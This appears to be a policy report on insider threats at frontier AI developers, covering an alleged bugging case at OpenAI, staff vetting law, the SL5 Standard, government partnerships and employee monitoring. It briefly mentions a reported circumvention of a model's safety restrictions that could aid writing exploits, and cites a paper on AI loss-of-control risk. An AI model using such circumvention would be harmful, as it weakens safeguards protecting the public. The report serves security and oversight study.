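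His lawyers explain the journey differently. They say he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend his paternity leave there with their newborn son. One of his lawyers said he was proud to work at OpenAI and that the arrest was a surprise, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026).

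Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first refused to release him. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bond, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque. But on 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. By then, according to a defence motion, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

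Federal prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His lawyer says he is complying with every condition of his release and does not intend to flee (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

The charge does not depend on who, if anyone, wanted the recordings, and prosecutors have not said what he might have planned to do with them. So even a conviction might not establish whether he was working for himself or someone else.

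A records check probably would not have kept Alfozan out. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had been a permanent resident since 2020. The nationality bar for select agents exempts permanent residents, so it would not have covered him. A suitability assessment might have covered his business interests, which CNBC reports include a role as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about that role. But foreign ties are a weak warning sign, because a great many immigrants at AI companies have family, savings or professional contacts abroad, and almost none of them hide recorders in conference rooms.

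### How much OpenAI staff could see

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

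One complaint was about OpenAI's practice of keeping most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but they offer little protection now that AI agents can easily search that much material.

Another complaint was that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack. Some employees feared that a determined person could still piece together crucial information from these services.

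OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights or other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive research. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI's recent actions showed its security program "doing its job", and that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and governments.

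Both accounts could be largely true. A company can guard its weights closely while giving most of its engineers access to the methods used to develop them. RAND found that algorithmic insights are much harder to contain than weights, and a shared repository makes them harder still to contain. But the critics are anonymous, and some of their complaints may be about practices OpenAI has already changed.

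The changes also began before the recorder came to light. According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who now leads work to secure OpenAI's internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026. That is a large commitment for a company competing to move quickly, and it suggests that the gaps were serious. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The August decision is some evidence against this, at least at OpenAI, though it came years after the first warnings.

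### Which insiders, and what they wanted

None of these cases involves a known infiltrator. Ding and Alfozan are both accused of having contact with outside organisations, which suggests recruitment but does not prove it. The Mistral leaker's motive is unknown. Posting a model for everyone to download is an unlikely way to make money from it, so enthusiasm or a wish for attention seems more likely than espionage.

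The contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work in April 2026 belong in a different group because they wanted to use the models, not take anything.

As the Justice Department describes them, neither the Google indictment nor the OpenAI complaint alleges that an employee took model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice such a theft, and one that did would have commercial reasons not to announce it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents insiders who were clumsy, who published what they took, or whose employers reported them to the FBI.

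The record of known cases may also understate the value of vetting. OpenAI's staff found a physical object, Mistral's model turned up on a public website, and Anthropic learned about its contractors from an outside tip. Background checks exposed none of these cases, but when a check works, the company rejects the applicant and there is no case to report.

### What the companies say about insiders

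Developers have begun to talk more openly about the threat from their own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into how several of them are responding.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 an FBI veteran has run its corporate security. The company has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of its offices, and it keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. It says it also has strict personnel vetting and access controls.

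Anthropic is the most explicit about which insiders it fears. In the securities filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, it said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more of them. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join. Federal guidance for pathogen laboratories describes the same two threats, the infiltrator and the coerced employee. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so the filing does not establish how common such applicants are, but it does state as fact that some have already applied.

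These measures guard against different people. Meta's separate building reduces the number of insiders but does not protect against a researcher who works there. Vetting and monitoring are meant to, but outsiders cannot check a claim that they are "strict". A more useful statement would specify whether the company expects its defences to hold against an engineer with legitimate access to the weights and help from a foreign government, or only against a curious colleague from another team.

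## Background vetting for staff who can reach model weights

A university that works with anthrax bacteria can rely on the FBI to check its staff against government records. AI companies have no such service for the people who can copy their model weights. They have to work from public records, commercial databases, references and whatever applicants choose to tell them, and employment law limits how they can collect and use much of this information.

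Companies can't easily get around this by applying for security clearances. According to RAND, an applicant for a US clearance must need classified information for their official duties and have a federal agency as a sponsor. The weights of a commercial model aren't classified, so an engineer who only works with them has no grounds to apply. A developer with a classified government contract can get clearances for the employees who work on it, but those employees may not be the ones who look after the weights.

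### What a company can find out

A company can confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs, search court records, and check names against the government's published sanctions lists. It can also search patents, publications and company registrations for undeclared business interests.

These ordinary checks should work fairly well against applicants with false identities, such as those Anthropic reported in its November 2026 securities filing. They have to invent a past, and a careful employer can call the university or insist on meeting them in person. The checks work less well against infiltrators who apply under their own names with real qualifications.

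A private company mainly lacks access to secret information. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, but private employers have no routine way to ask. They also can't search the FBI's criminal files unless a law authorises it, so they depend on commercial firms that collect court records. These firms can miss convictions in places they didn't search, and convictions abroad are even harder to find.

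### Limits in employment law

Legislators wrote most employment-screening law with ordinary jobs in mind, not jobs in which one person could hand a frontier model to a foreign government.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers can't ask about an applicant's disabilities before making a job offer. They also can't give a psychological test designed to reveal a mental disorder, because it counts as a medical examination. After making an offer, they can ask medical questions if they ask everyone entering the same kind of job. They can withdraw the offer because of a disability only for reasons that are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Once someone has started work, medical questions must also meet that standard. An AI company could therefore ask everyone offered a job with access to model weights whether they have had psychiatric treatment, but it would struggle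 to justify rejecting someone just for having had it.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally stops employers from favouring citizens over permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum in hiring or firing. Both laws have exceptions for certain government requirements, but a company that decided on its own to reject everyone born in China would probably break the law. A company would face less legal risk if it asked all applicants for a sensitive job about foreign contacts, second jobs and financial interests, and judged the answers by the same standard.

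The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. A narrow exception covers employees whom a company reasonably suspects of involvement in a specific theft or other loss. Because polygraphs have a poor record in screening, AI companies probably lose little from the ban.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. The employer must tell the applicant in writing, get written permission, and provide a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

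#### California

California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has rules that go further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* focuses on the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers outside firms' reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. An employer that commissions such a report must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written authorisation, and let them request a copy.

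Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a candidate. His concern is reasonable when the candidate is a real foreign agent, who would learn how much the company knew. But most candidates whose reports raise concerns will be harmless, and the right to see the report lets them find out if the firm has confused them with someone else.

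The ICRAA is also less strict when an employer is investigating suspected misconduct, so it hampers routine screening more than inquiries into specific suspicions. Doing routine checks in-house avoids only part of the problem, because an employer that gathers public records about someone's character for hiring purposes generally has to share those records with that person too, unless the person waives the right.

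California also restricts which facts employers can consider. Most can't ask about a criminal record before making a conditional offer, and they can't ask about an old arrest that never led to a conviction. A pathogen laboratory in another state might therefore weigh several old arrests, as federal guidance suggests, while an AI company in San Francisco can't ask about them.

### The SL5 Standard

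The fullest published plan for vetting within these limits is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as a preliminary draft in March 2026. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier developers to be able by 2028 or 2029 to withstand the most powerful states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 study of model weights. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

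#### The five sensitivity levels

Under the draft, a company would give every position a sensitivity level, or SenL, based on how much access the job provides to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for weight custodians, who have the most direct control over the weights. The company would review the levels every year and whenever a job's duties changed significantly.

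Everyone, even at SenL-1, would fill in a "Private SF-86". The original, Standard Form 86, is the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants and covers past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, finances, drug use, criminal history and some aspects of mental health. The company would check answers on the private version against sources private employers can lawfully use.

The form is less effective when a private company uses it. Knowingly lying on the government's version is a federal crime, and investigators can check the answers against government files. Someone who lies to an AI company usually risks only their job, and the company may have no records to check the answers against. To comply with disability law, the company would also have to drop some of the medical questions or save them until after the job offer.

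At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company would also interview the person and their references to judge character and reliability. What people have to agree to becomes stricter at higher levels:

- SenL-1 and SenL-2: a standard confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement that the company monitors its systems
- SenL-3: reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs
- SenL-4: giving notice of travel and acknowledging the dual authorization rules
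- SenL-5: following special procedures for custodians and accepting restrictions that last after they leave

In California, the restrictions on former custodians could protect secrets, but state law makes bans on joining a rival unenforceable.

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and whenever someone moved to a higher level or monitoring raised a concern. This is much more frequent than the FBI's assessment of select agent staff, which can last three years. It is also odd that the interval varies so little between levels. The people who could do the most damage would be checked only five months sooner than those who could do the least. A company with 2,000 employees would have to rescreen more than 1,300 people a year even if all of them were at SenL-1. The money for this might be better spent on longer interviews with the company's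 custodians.

The draft lets people start work with provisional access before their vetting is complete, provided the company adds other controls. This is risky, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned from hiring people before it had finished investigating them.

#### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and do not claim it would stop the attacker they describe. An organisation with 1,000 experts could coach a candidate, or pressure an honest employee who had already passed every check. The draft's dual authorization rules are partly a response to this weakness.

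It suggests that companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation. It does not resolve how companies could screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, which is a large omission because the industry recruits so heavily from abroad.

The government's role became more prominent in June 2026. A version of the standard that Thiergart and colleagues updated on 4 June, apparently a working copy, adds text on vetting people with unescorted access to the isolated systems that hold the weights. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now describes two ways to vet them. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates people and judges the results under its existing powers. The other is the five-level system, which companies can run alone but which "would benefit greatly from government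 information-sharing".

The task force says a partnership would provide the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. The revised text no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews and leaves the details to a separate framework document. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, from the same version, still lists whether private vetting is sufficient and whether the monitoring would be feasible under California law.

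Like the task force, Nevo wants a national effort. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a government program to protect AI systems, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

### What the government has offered

In early June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on AI and national security. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats, staging joint practice attacks and improving security at data centres.

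The phrase about vetting leaves unclear which employees the agencies would check, which records they would use, and whether they or the company would make the decision. The FBI, which runs the checks on select agent staff, is not one of the agencies responsible for the partnerships. The memorandum must operate within existing law, so it does not remove any legal barriers to sharing government records with a private employer. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that participation is voluntary.

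The 120 days ended in early October 2026. No agency seems to have announced that it is vetting AI company staff, although an agency might well keep such an arrangement confidential.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI, does not include staff vetting among its controls. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an oversight committee of the board. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended.

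Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to have minimum internal standards for "technical safety controls" in place by 31 January 2027. A company could count limits on access to weights as a technical control, but the published commitments do not require it to investigate anyone's background. The accord may even increase the need for vetting, because the companies also promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, and some of those auditors may need an insider's access to do their work.

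### How nuclear power plants vet private staff

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, and the government requires them to vet their staff and helps them do it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rules, a plant operator must verify a person's identity and check their work history, credit history and reputation before letting them enter protected areas without an escort. The person must also undergo a psychological assessment and pass drug and alcohol tests. The operator sends the person's fingerprints to the commission, which obtains any criminal record from the FBI and passes it back. The operator then decides whether to grant access.

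After that, staff take random drug and alcohol tests and must report arrests, while supervisors and colleagues watch for worrying changes in behaviour. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three years for some of the most sensitive jobs. Anyone the operator refuses can find out why and ask for a review.

If a similar law required AI companies to carry out psychological assessments, they would be in a much better position to defend themselves under disability law than if they chose to do them on their own. A common standard would also stop a developer from gaining an advantage by hiring faster and checking less.

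Copying the nuclear rules exactly would not give AI companies the information they most lack, because a fingerprint check finds criminal records, not suspected contacts with foreign intelligence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every nuclear plant and can inspect how operators apply the rules. No federal agency licenses frontier developers, so Congress would have to decide who would supervise their vetting.

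### The export-control letter to Anthropic

A government can exclude people by nationality instead of investigating them individually. For a little over two weeks in June 2026, the US government in effect did this to the foreign staff of one AI company.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most powerful. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety restrictions. The workaround could have helped users find unknown software flaws and write code to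 exploit them.

The department could treat employees in California as an export problem because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to their country of nationality. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked with the rule for decades.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but none of the exemptions covered Fable 5. Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*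 (2026).

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the department withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

The letter's legal basis was weak. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and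 that the law did not require them to.

The order's stated concern was what the models could do in the wrong hands, so it was not a considered policy on insiders. But Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had already considered barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept this out of an executive order earlier in June. The withdrawal applied only to the models named in the letter, so the department could issue a similar order for a later model.

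### Comparing the three designs

Company vetting, government checks and exclusion by nationality would each catch different people. The cases of known or suspected insiders give a rough idea of who each would catch.

Excluding people by nationality works least well. Bruce Ivins, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen were Americans. The two scientists whom the Winnipeg laboratory dismissed were Canadian citizens, so a Canadian rule against foreigners would not have excluded them. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is a Saudi citizen but also a permanent US resident, and American export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens. The June letter would not have covered him if he had worked at Anthropic.

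A nationality rule is quick to apply and requires no judgement of character. It also addresses the risk that some governments will put pressure on their citizens' relatives at home. But those governments can also pressure the relatives of naturalized Americans. The rule would also exclude many harmless people from an industry in which most leading researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad.

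Just Security would replace nationality screening with questions about what a person does. Under section 126.18 of the US arms export regulations, nationality alone does not rule out certain transfers to foreign staff. The employer can instead screen people for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, and business ties. This is fairer to someone who left a country years ago and never went back, but it helps less for someone who calls their parents there every week, because a contacts test can then be close to a nationality test. How much it helps them depends largely on whether the company treats family calls as a reason to ask more questions or to refuse access.

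Nationality would still matter for a few tasks. A model that answers questions about weapons might produce technical data covered by the arms export rules, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to receive it. Just Security proposes keeping those employees away from certain weapons-related tests while letting them use the model for other work.

Government checks are the most promising defence against people who work for a foreign intelligence service, provided an American agency already knows about the connection. They help much less against an employee with a private grudge and no record. In Just Security's version, the government would withhold sensitive information from the company and send it only a recommendation about access. This would reduce the conflict with the ICRAA, because the company would have no intelligence file to disclose. Just Security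 also suggests that Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

If the government gives only a recommendation without its reasons, the company can't tell whether a negative answer is based on solid intelligence or mistaken identity, and employees can't correct errors in a file they can't see. The government would also gain influence over who works at a private company, which might become a problem if the two were in a dispute. People refused access should at least be able to appeal to someone who can read the file.

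Vetting by the company is the only design that developers can adopt now without anyone's permission. It is suited to finding facts that are public but easily overlooked, such as Alfozan's reported role at a Saudi investment firm. Its main weakness, apart from the company's lack of access to secret information, is that the company is judging people it badly wants to hire. A manager who has spent months recruiting a star researcher may not examine an unexplained source of income very carefully.

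The best arrangement for the most sensitive jobs would probably combine company and government checks, much as the rules for Tier 1 agents do. The government would search its own records for a short list of disqualifying facts, and the company would judge everything else. Both would have to approve each person. This arrangement would need a new law, and it would make sense only for people who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards.

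### Assigning levels to three people

A developer that adopts the SL5 levels may have to classify a weight custodian, a researcher who only sends questions to an unreleased model, and an outside evaluator who works in its offices. The two lower assignments in the table are matters of judgement, because the published standard describes the middle levels less clearly than the top and bottom ones.

| Person | Level | Checks before access | Main obligations |
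|---|---|---|---|
| Weight custodian | SenL-5 | Disclosure form, interviews with the person and their references, and a government check if one is available | Custodian procedures, travel notice, reporting of foreign contacts, restrictions after leaving |
| Researcher who only queries an unreleased model | SenL-3 | Disclosure form and a review of foreign contacts | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
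| Embedded evaluator who only queries the model | SenL-3 | The same as the researcher, carried out by someone other than the developer | Reporting of foreign contacts, confidentiality limited to genuine secrets |

The custodian is the easiest to classify, because this person could copy the weights. The developer should also ask how many custodians it needs.

A researcher who can only query a model can misuse it but can't take the weights. Just Security likewise recommends closer review of foreign contacts for people who query unreleased models, and more rigorous scrutiny for those who could move the weights. The level of vetting should depend on what the researcher asks the model to do. Someone who tests whether it can help design a biological weapon may see dangerous answers without having access to the weights, so SenL-4 might be more suitable.

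The evaluator has the same access as the researcher, so both should have the same level. If the work required direct access to the weights, for example to study the model's internal workings, the evaluator would move up to at least SenL-4. Under the draft, people at SenL-4 still need a SenL-5 colleague to escort them in the areas that house the protected systems.

The usual obligations suit the evaluator less well. Limits on second jobs make little sense for someone whose main employer is another organisation, and an evaluation group may legitimately work with several rival developers. An overly broad confidentiality agreement could stop the evaluator from publishing the findings the developer least wants people to read.

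If the developer can reject an evaluator without giving reasons, it can use security as a pretext to keep out its toughest critics. The evaluator's employer could do the background checks to an agreed standard, or an independent firm could do them and report only whether the person had passed. The developer would still need the power to suspend access in an emergency, but it should have to explain a permanent refusal to someone outside the company.

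## Continuous monitoring of staff in laboratories and AI companies

A background check can find only what happened before the day of the check, so employers need to learn about later changes in other ways. The term "continuous monitoring" covers three different methods. An employer can keep checking outside records, such as court filings and credit files. It can use software to analyse staff computer use and door access. Or it can rely on staff to report concerns about themselves and each other. A new debt might appear in a credit file and an unusual download in a system log, but a spoken threat to a colleague would probably appear in neither.

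### Repeated checks of outside records

For decades the US government reinvestigated people with security clearances on a fixed schedule, typically every ten years for a Secret clearance and every five or six for Top Secret. Someone arrested a month after passing could keep their access for years before the next investigation, unless somebody reported the arrest.

Continuous vetting is meant to close that gap. Agencies enrol cleared staff in a system that automatically searches criminal, financial and other records and sends an alert when something new appears. Officials check whether the alert is valid and decide whether to investigate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, stopped routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted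 Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Contractors must still update their background questionnaire every five years, as DCSA (2026) announced in May.

The best published figures on how early continuous vetting finds problems are from slides that DCSA (2021) prepared for contractors. It found them 7 years and 1 month before the next reinvestigation was due for people with Secret clearances, and 2 years and 7 months before for people with Top Secret clearances. In one case that year, authorities apprehended an enrolled person and removed their access. An official told the Department of War that the government might otherwise not have learned of the situation for another five and a half years.

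These figures probably overstate the benefit. They compare an alert with the next scheduled investigation, but an employer may learn about an arrest before then from the employee or a supervisor. In the same slides, DCSA counted 44,000 valid alerts, of which only 43 percent concerned something the government had not previously known.

#### What the alerts contain

Most of the alerts in 2021 were about crime or money. Serious cases are a small share, at least at the Department of Homeland Security, which handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter. It rated 92 percent of them low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high, and took an average of 13 days to review each one, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. The high-risk share still amounts to about 10,000 alerts. Someone also has to read the low-risk alerts, which aren't necessarily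 false, since they may correctly report minor matters.

Investigating an alert can take much longer than the search that produced it. Alert cases awaiting further investigation at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the people they intend to cover. The council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

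Like an initial records check, continuous vetting can't find what no one has recorded. Some employers hope that social media will reveal what records miss, but *Our Approach*, by MITRE, a research organisation that studies insider threats, reports that nobody has yet shown social media to be useful for identifying insider risk in advance.

AI companies can copy the schedule of repeated background checks more easily than the searches themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that they repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly. The companies would have to use the same commercial sources they use when hiring, with the same gaps. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for people with clearances, calculates that the government's system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrolled people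 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a company with 2,000 employees would receive about 23 alerts a quarter, which would be manageable.

### Logs and anomaly detection

Each entry in an access log typically records which account acted, what it opened or copied, when, from which machine and how much data moved. A pathogen laboratory can keep a similar log of its doors. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (Jonsson, Cole and colleagues, 2013) describes university laboratories that combine key cards or biometric scanners with cameras in key places, and whose responsible officials check the physical inventory every quarter.

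Software can search a log in two main ways. It can apply a fixed rule, such as raising an alarm whenever anyone sends more than a set amount of data to an outside address. It can also learn what is normal for a person or team and flag departures from it, which is called anomaly detection. For example, anomaly detection could flag an engineer who usually works on the company's website and suddenly lists the directories that hold model weights, because this differs from the engineer's past activity and that of their colleagues. The engineer would break no fixed rule if their account had permission.

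Software monitoring is the fastest of the three kinds of monitoring. It can raise an alarm within seconds and even block a transfer before it finishes. Record checks can't reveal a problem until a court or bank has recorded it, and by then the model weights could already have been stolen.

Stealing model weights is hard to detect because it involves many of the same actions as working with them. A researcher might copy a terabyte of saved model versions from one computing cluster to another at night, when the computers are less busy, and might do so for the first time in months because a new experiment has started. A thief preparing to remove the same files might enter identical commands. The destination of the files is a better clue than their size, and a recorded reason for the transfer is better still, because someone can check it.

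A very simple rule applied to door logs would have flagged Bruce Ivins's late nights in September 2001, but also any scientist whose animals needed attention at night. The alarm would have been useful only if someone had asked Ivins what he was doing there and checked his answer against the experiment.

#### How many false alarms to expect

No AI developer appears to have published how often its monitoring catches staff who misuse their access, or how often it flags staff who don't. Any detection rate would depend heavily on staged thefts because there are so few real cases to test on.

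Dangerous insiders are rare, so any check for them produces mostly false positives, and continuous monitoring repeats the check every day. Suppose a software detector checks each of a company's 2,000 employees once a day for 250 working days, or 500,000 checks a year. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce about 500 false alarms a year, or two every working day. A small team could investigate those. But if the company runs 20 such detectors and they rarely flag the same events, the team will face about 40 false alarms a day and will probably start closing alarms unread.

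Monitoring fewer people greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If a company monitored only 50 employees with access to the model weights, one detector with the same error rate would raise 12 or 13 false alarms a year. Even if the company accepted ten times the error rate to catch subtler behaviour, it would have only about 125 false alarms a year to investigate.

SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2025), written for the American securities industry, warns that monitoring software will "often be useless" without staff who have the training and counterintelligence skills to use it.

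#### What the SL5 draft asks for

Thiergart and colleagues propose monitoring that increases across their five sensitivity levels. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, the company would periodically check criminal records and audit accounts. At SenL-5, it would intensively monitor what weight custodians do on the isolated systems that hold the weights. The draft gives little detail on the levels in between, and leaves the techniques and the thresholds for raising an alarm to a separate framework document. Without those thresholds, nobody can estimate how many false alarms the scheme would produce.

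The draft would have security, legal and human resources staff work together on insider threats, and suspend a person's access when signs of risk appear. The federal guidance it builds on suggests including personnel records, because disputes with colleagues and persistent resentment precede some insider crimes. It also warns that using those records raises serious privacy concerns.

The draft would allow only tested and signed programs to run in the isolated enclaves that hold the weights, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. This rule may improve detection more than closer monitoring would. Normal activity in the enclaves would be narrow and repetitive, so unusual activity would be much easier to notice than on a research network where people improvise.

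#### What the logs miss

An employee can photograph a screen, remember a training method, or take small amounts of data over a long period without crossing any monitoring threshold. People who maintain the monitoring system know the thresholds and may be able to change them. A door log records that a microbiologist entered a room but not what they did inside. OpenAI's staff learned of the recorder in the company's conference room by coming across it.

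*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might escape human oversight, describes an AI lab that has central monitoring with anomaly detection, limits on how fast employees' devices can send data out, and a rule that several people must approve access to especially sensitive assets. Even with these controls, the lab expects to resist only unsophisticated insiders and non-state attackers, which is a modest aim, though real developers may do better or worse.

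### Reports by colleagues and by the person concerned

A colleague may notice a change in someone before it appears in any record or log. Select agent rules therefore require laboratories with Tier 1 agents to have procedures for self-reporting and peer reporting. The speed of this monitoring varies widely because a colleague can raise a concern the same afternoon or keep it private for years.

In a 2003 study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and co-workers were generally willing to report behaviour with an obvious connection to security, such as apparent spying, but reluctant to report personal problems such as heavy drinking or debt. Many could not see what those problems had to do with protecting secrets. Their doubt was reasonable, since most people who drink too much never betray anyone. Because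 of this reluctance, however, an instruction to "report anything concerning" will probably produce few reports of the early signs that managers most want to hear about.

A more specific request might work better. A laboratory could ask staff to report a colleague who works alone with a pathogen without an explanation, and an AI company could ask them to report anyone who borrows another person's login. Colleagues can observe these behaviours without diagnosing anyone. Jonsson and colleagues say more broadly that staff should be alert to aggression, depression, high stress and suspicious behaviour because these may signal substance abuse, but many people in any demanding laboratory would fit that list.

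DCSA's 2021 figures suggest that reporting works fairly well for some problems. When the information in an alert was already known, the person or someone else had presumably reported it in most cases. But people may be more willing to report an arrest or a bankruptcy when they expect the government to find it anyway. The figures don't measure how often people report a colleague's threats or their own depression, because these generate no alerts to compare with the reports.

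Reports can also be wrong, as they were about Steven Hatfill in the anthrax investigation. When many people report the same person, they may just share a dislike of that person or have heard the same rumour.

#### The 2025 shutdown at Fort Detrick

At the end of April 2025, the National Institutes of Health halted research at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, which studied Ebola and other dangerous viruses. The facility is on the same base as the Army laboratory where Ivins worked but is a separate institution. The health department called the halt a safety stand-down and said that personnel issues involving contract staff had compromised the facility's safety culture.

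An unnamed source told reporters that one worker had made a hole in another's protective equipment after a romantic quarrel, and that the facility had dismissed the worker responsible. An official also told reporters that the director was on leave for failing to report the incident promptly. The department publicly confirmed the personnel problem but not these details, so the quarrel and the damage remain allegations.

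If the account is accurate, a records check would have been almost useless, because a quarrel between colleagues creates no court file. The door log would have shown two people entering a place they were both authorised to enter. A camera might have recorded the damage if it covered the equipment. The best chance of preventing the damage was for someone who knew about the quarrel to tell a manager, who could then have separated the two people or paused their access. It is unclear whether anyone else knew how serious the quarrel was.

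The alleged delay suggests that peer reporting also needs a route past managers who have reasons to keep an incident quiet. A director who expects the whole facility to close has a very strong reason to keep quiet about one. Stopping work may well have been right if the safety problems went beyond one incident, but staff elsewhere could reasonably conclude that reporting a colleague might halt everyone's experiments.

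### Whether monitoring teaches people to hide their problems

The main objection to continuous monitoring is that it can discourage the self-reporting it depends on. If employees who admit to depression, debt or a mistake lose their access, others will learn to hide such problems. They may avoid treatment, borrow from someone who keeps no records, or conceal a lapse that a foreign intelligence officer could later use to blackmail them. The employer would then know less about its staff despite monitoring them more. Records and logs can't replace self-reporting, because an untreated illness that someone never mentions may leave no trace in either.

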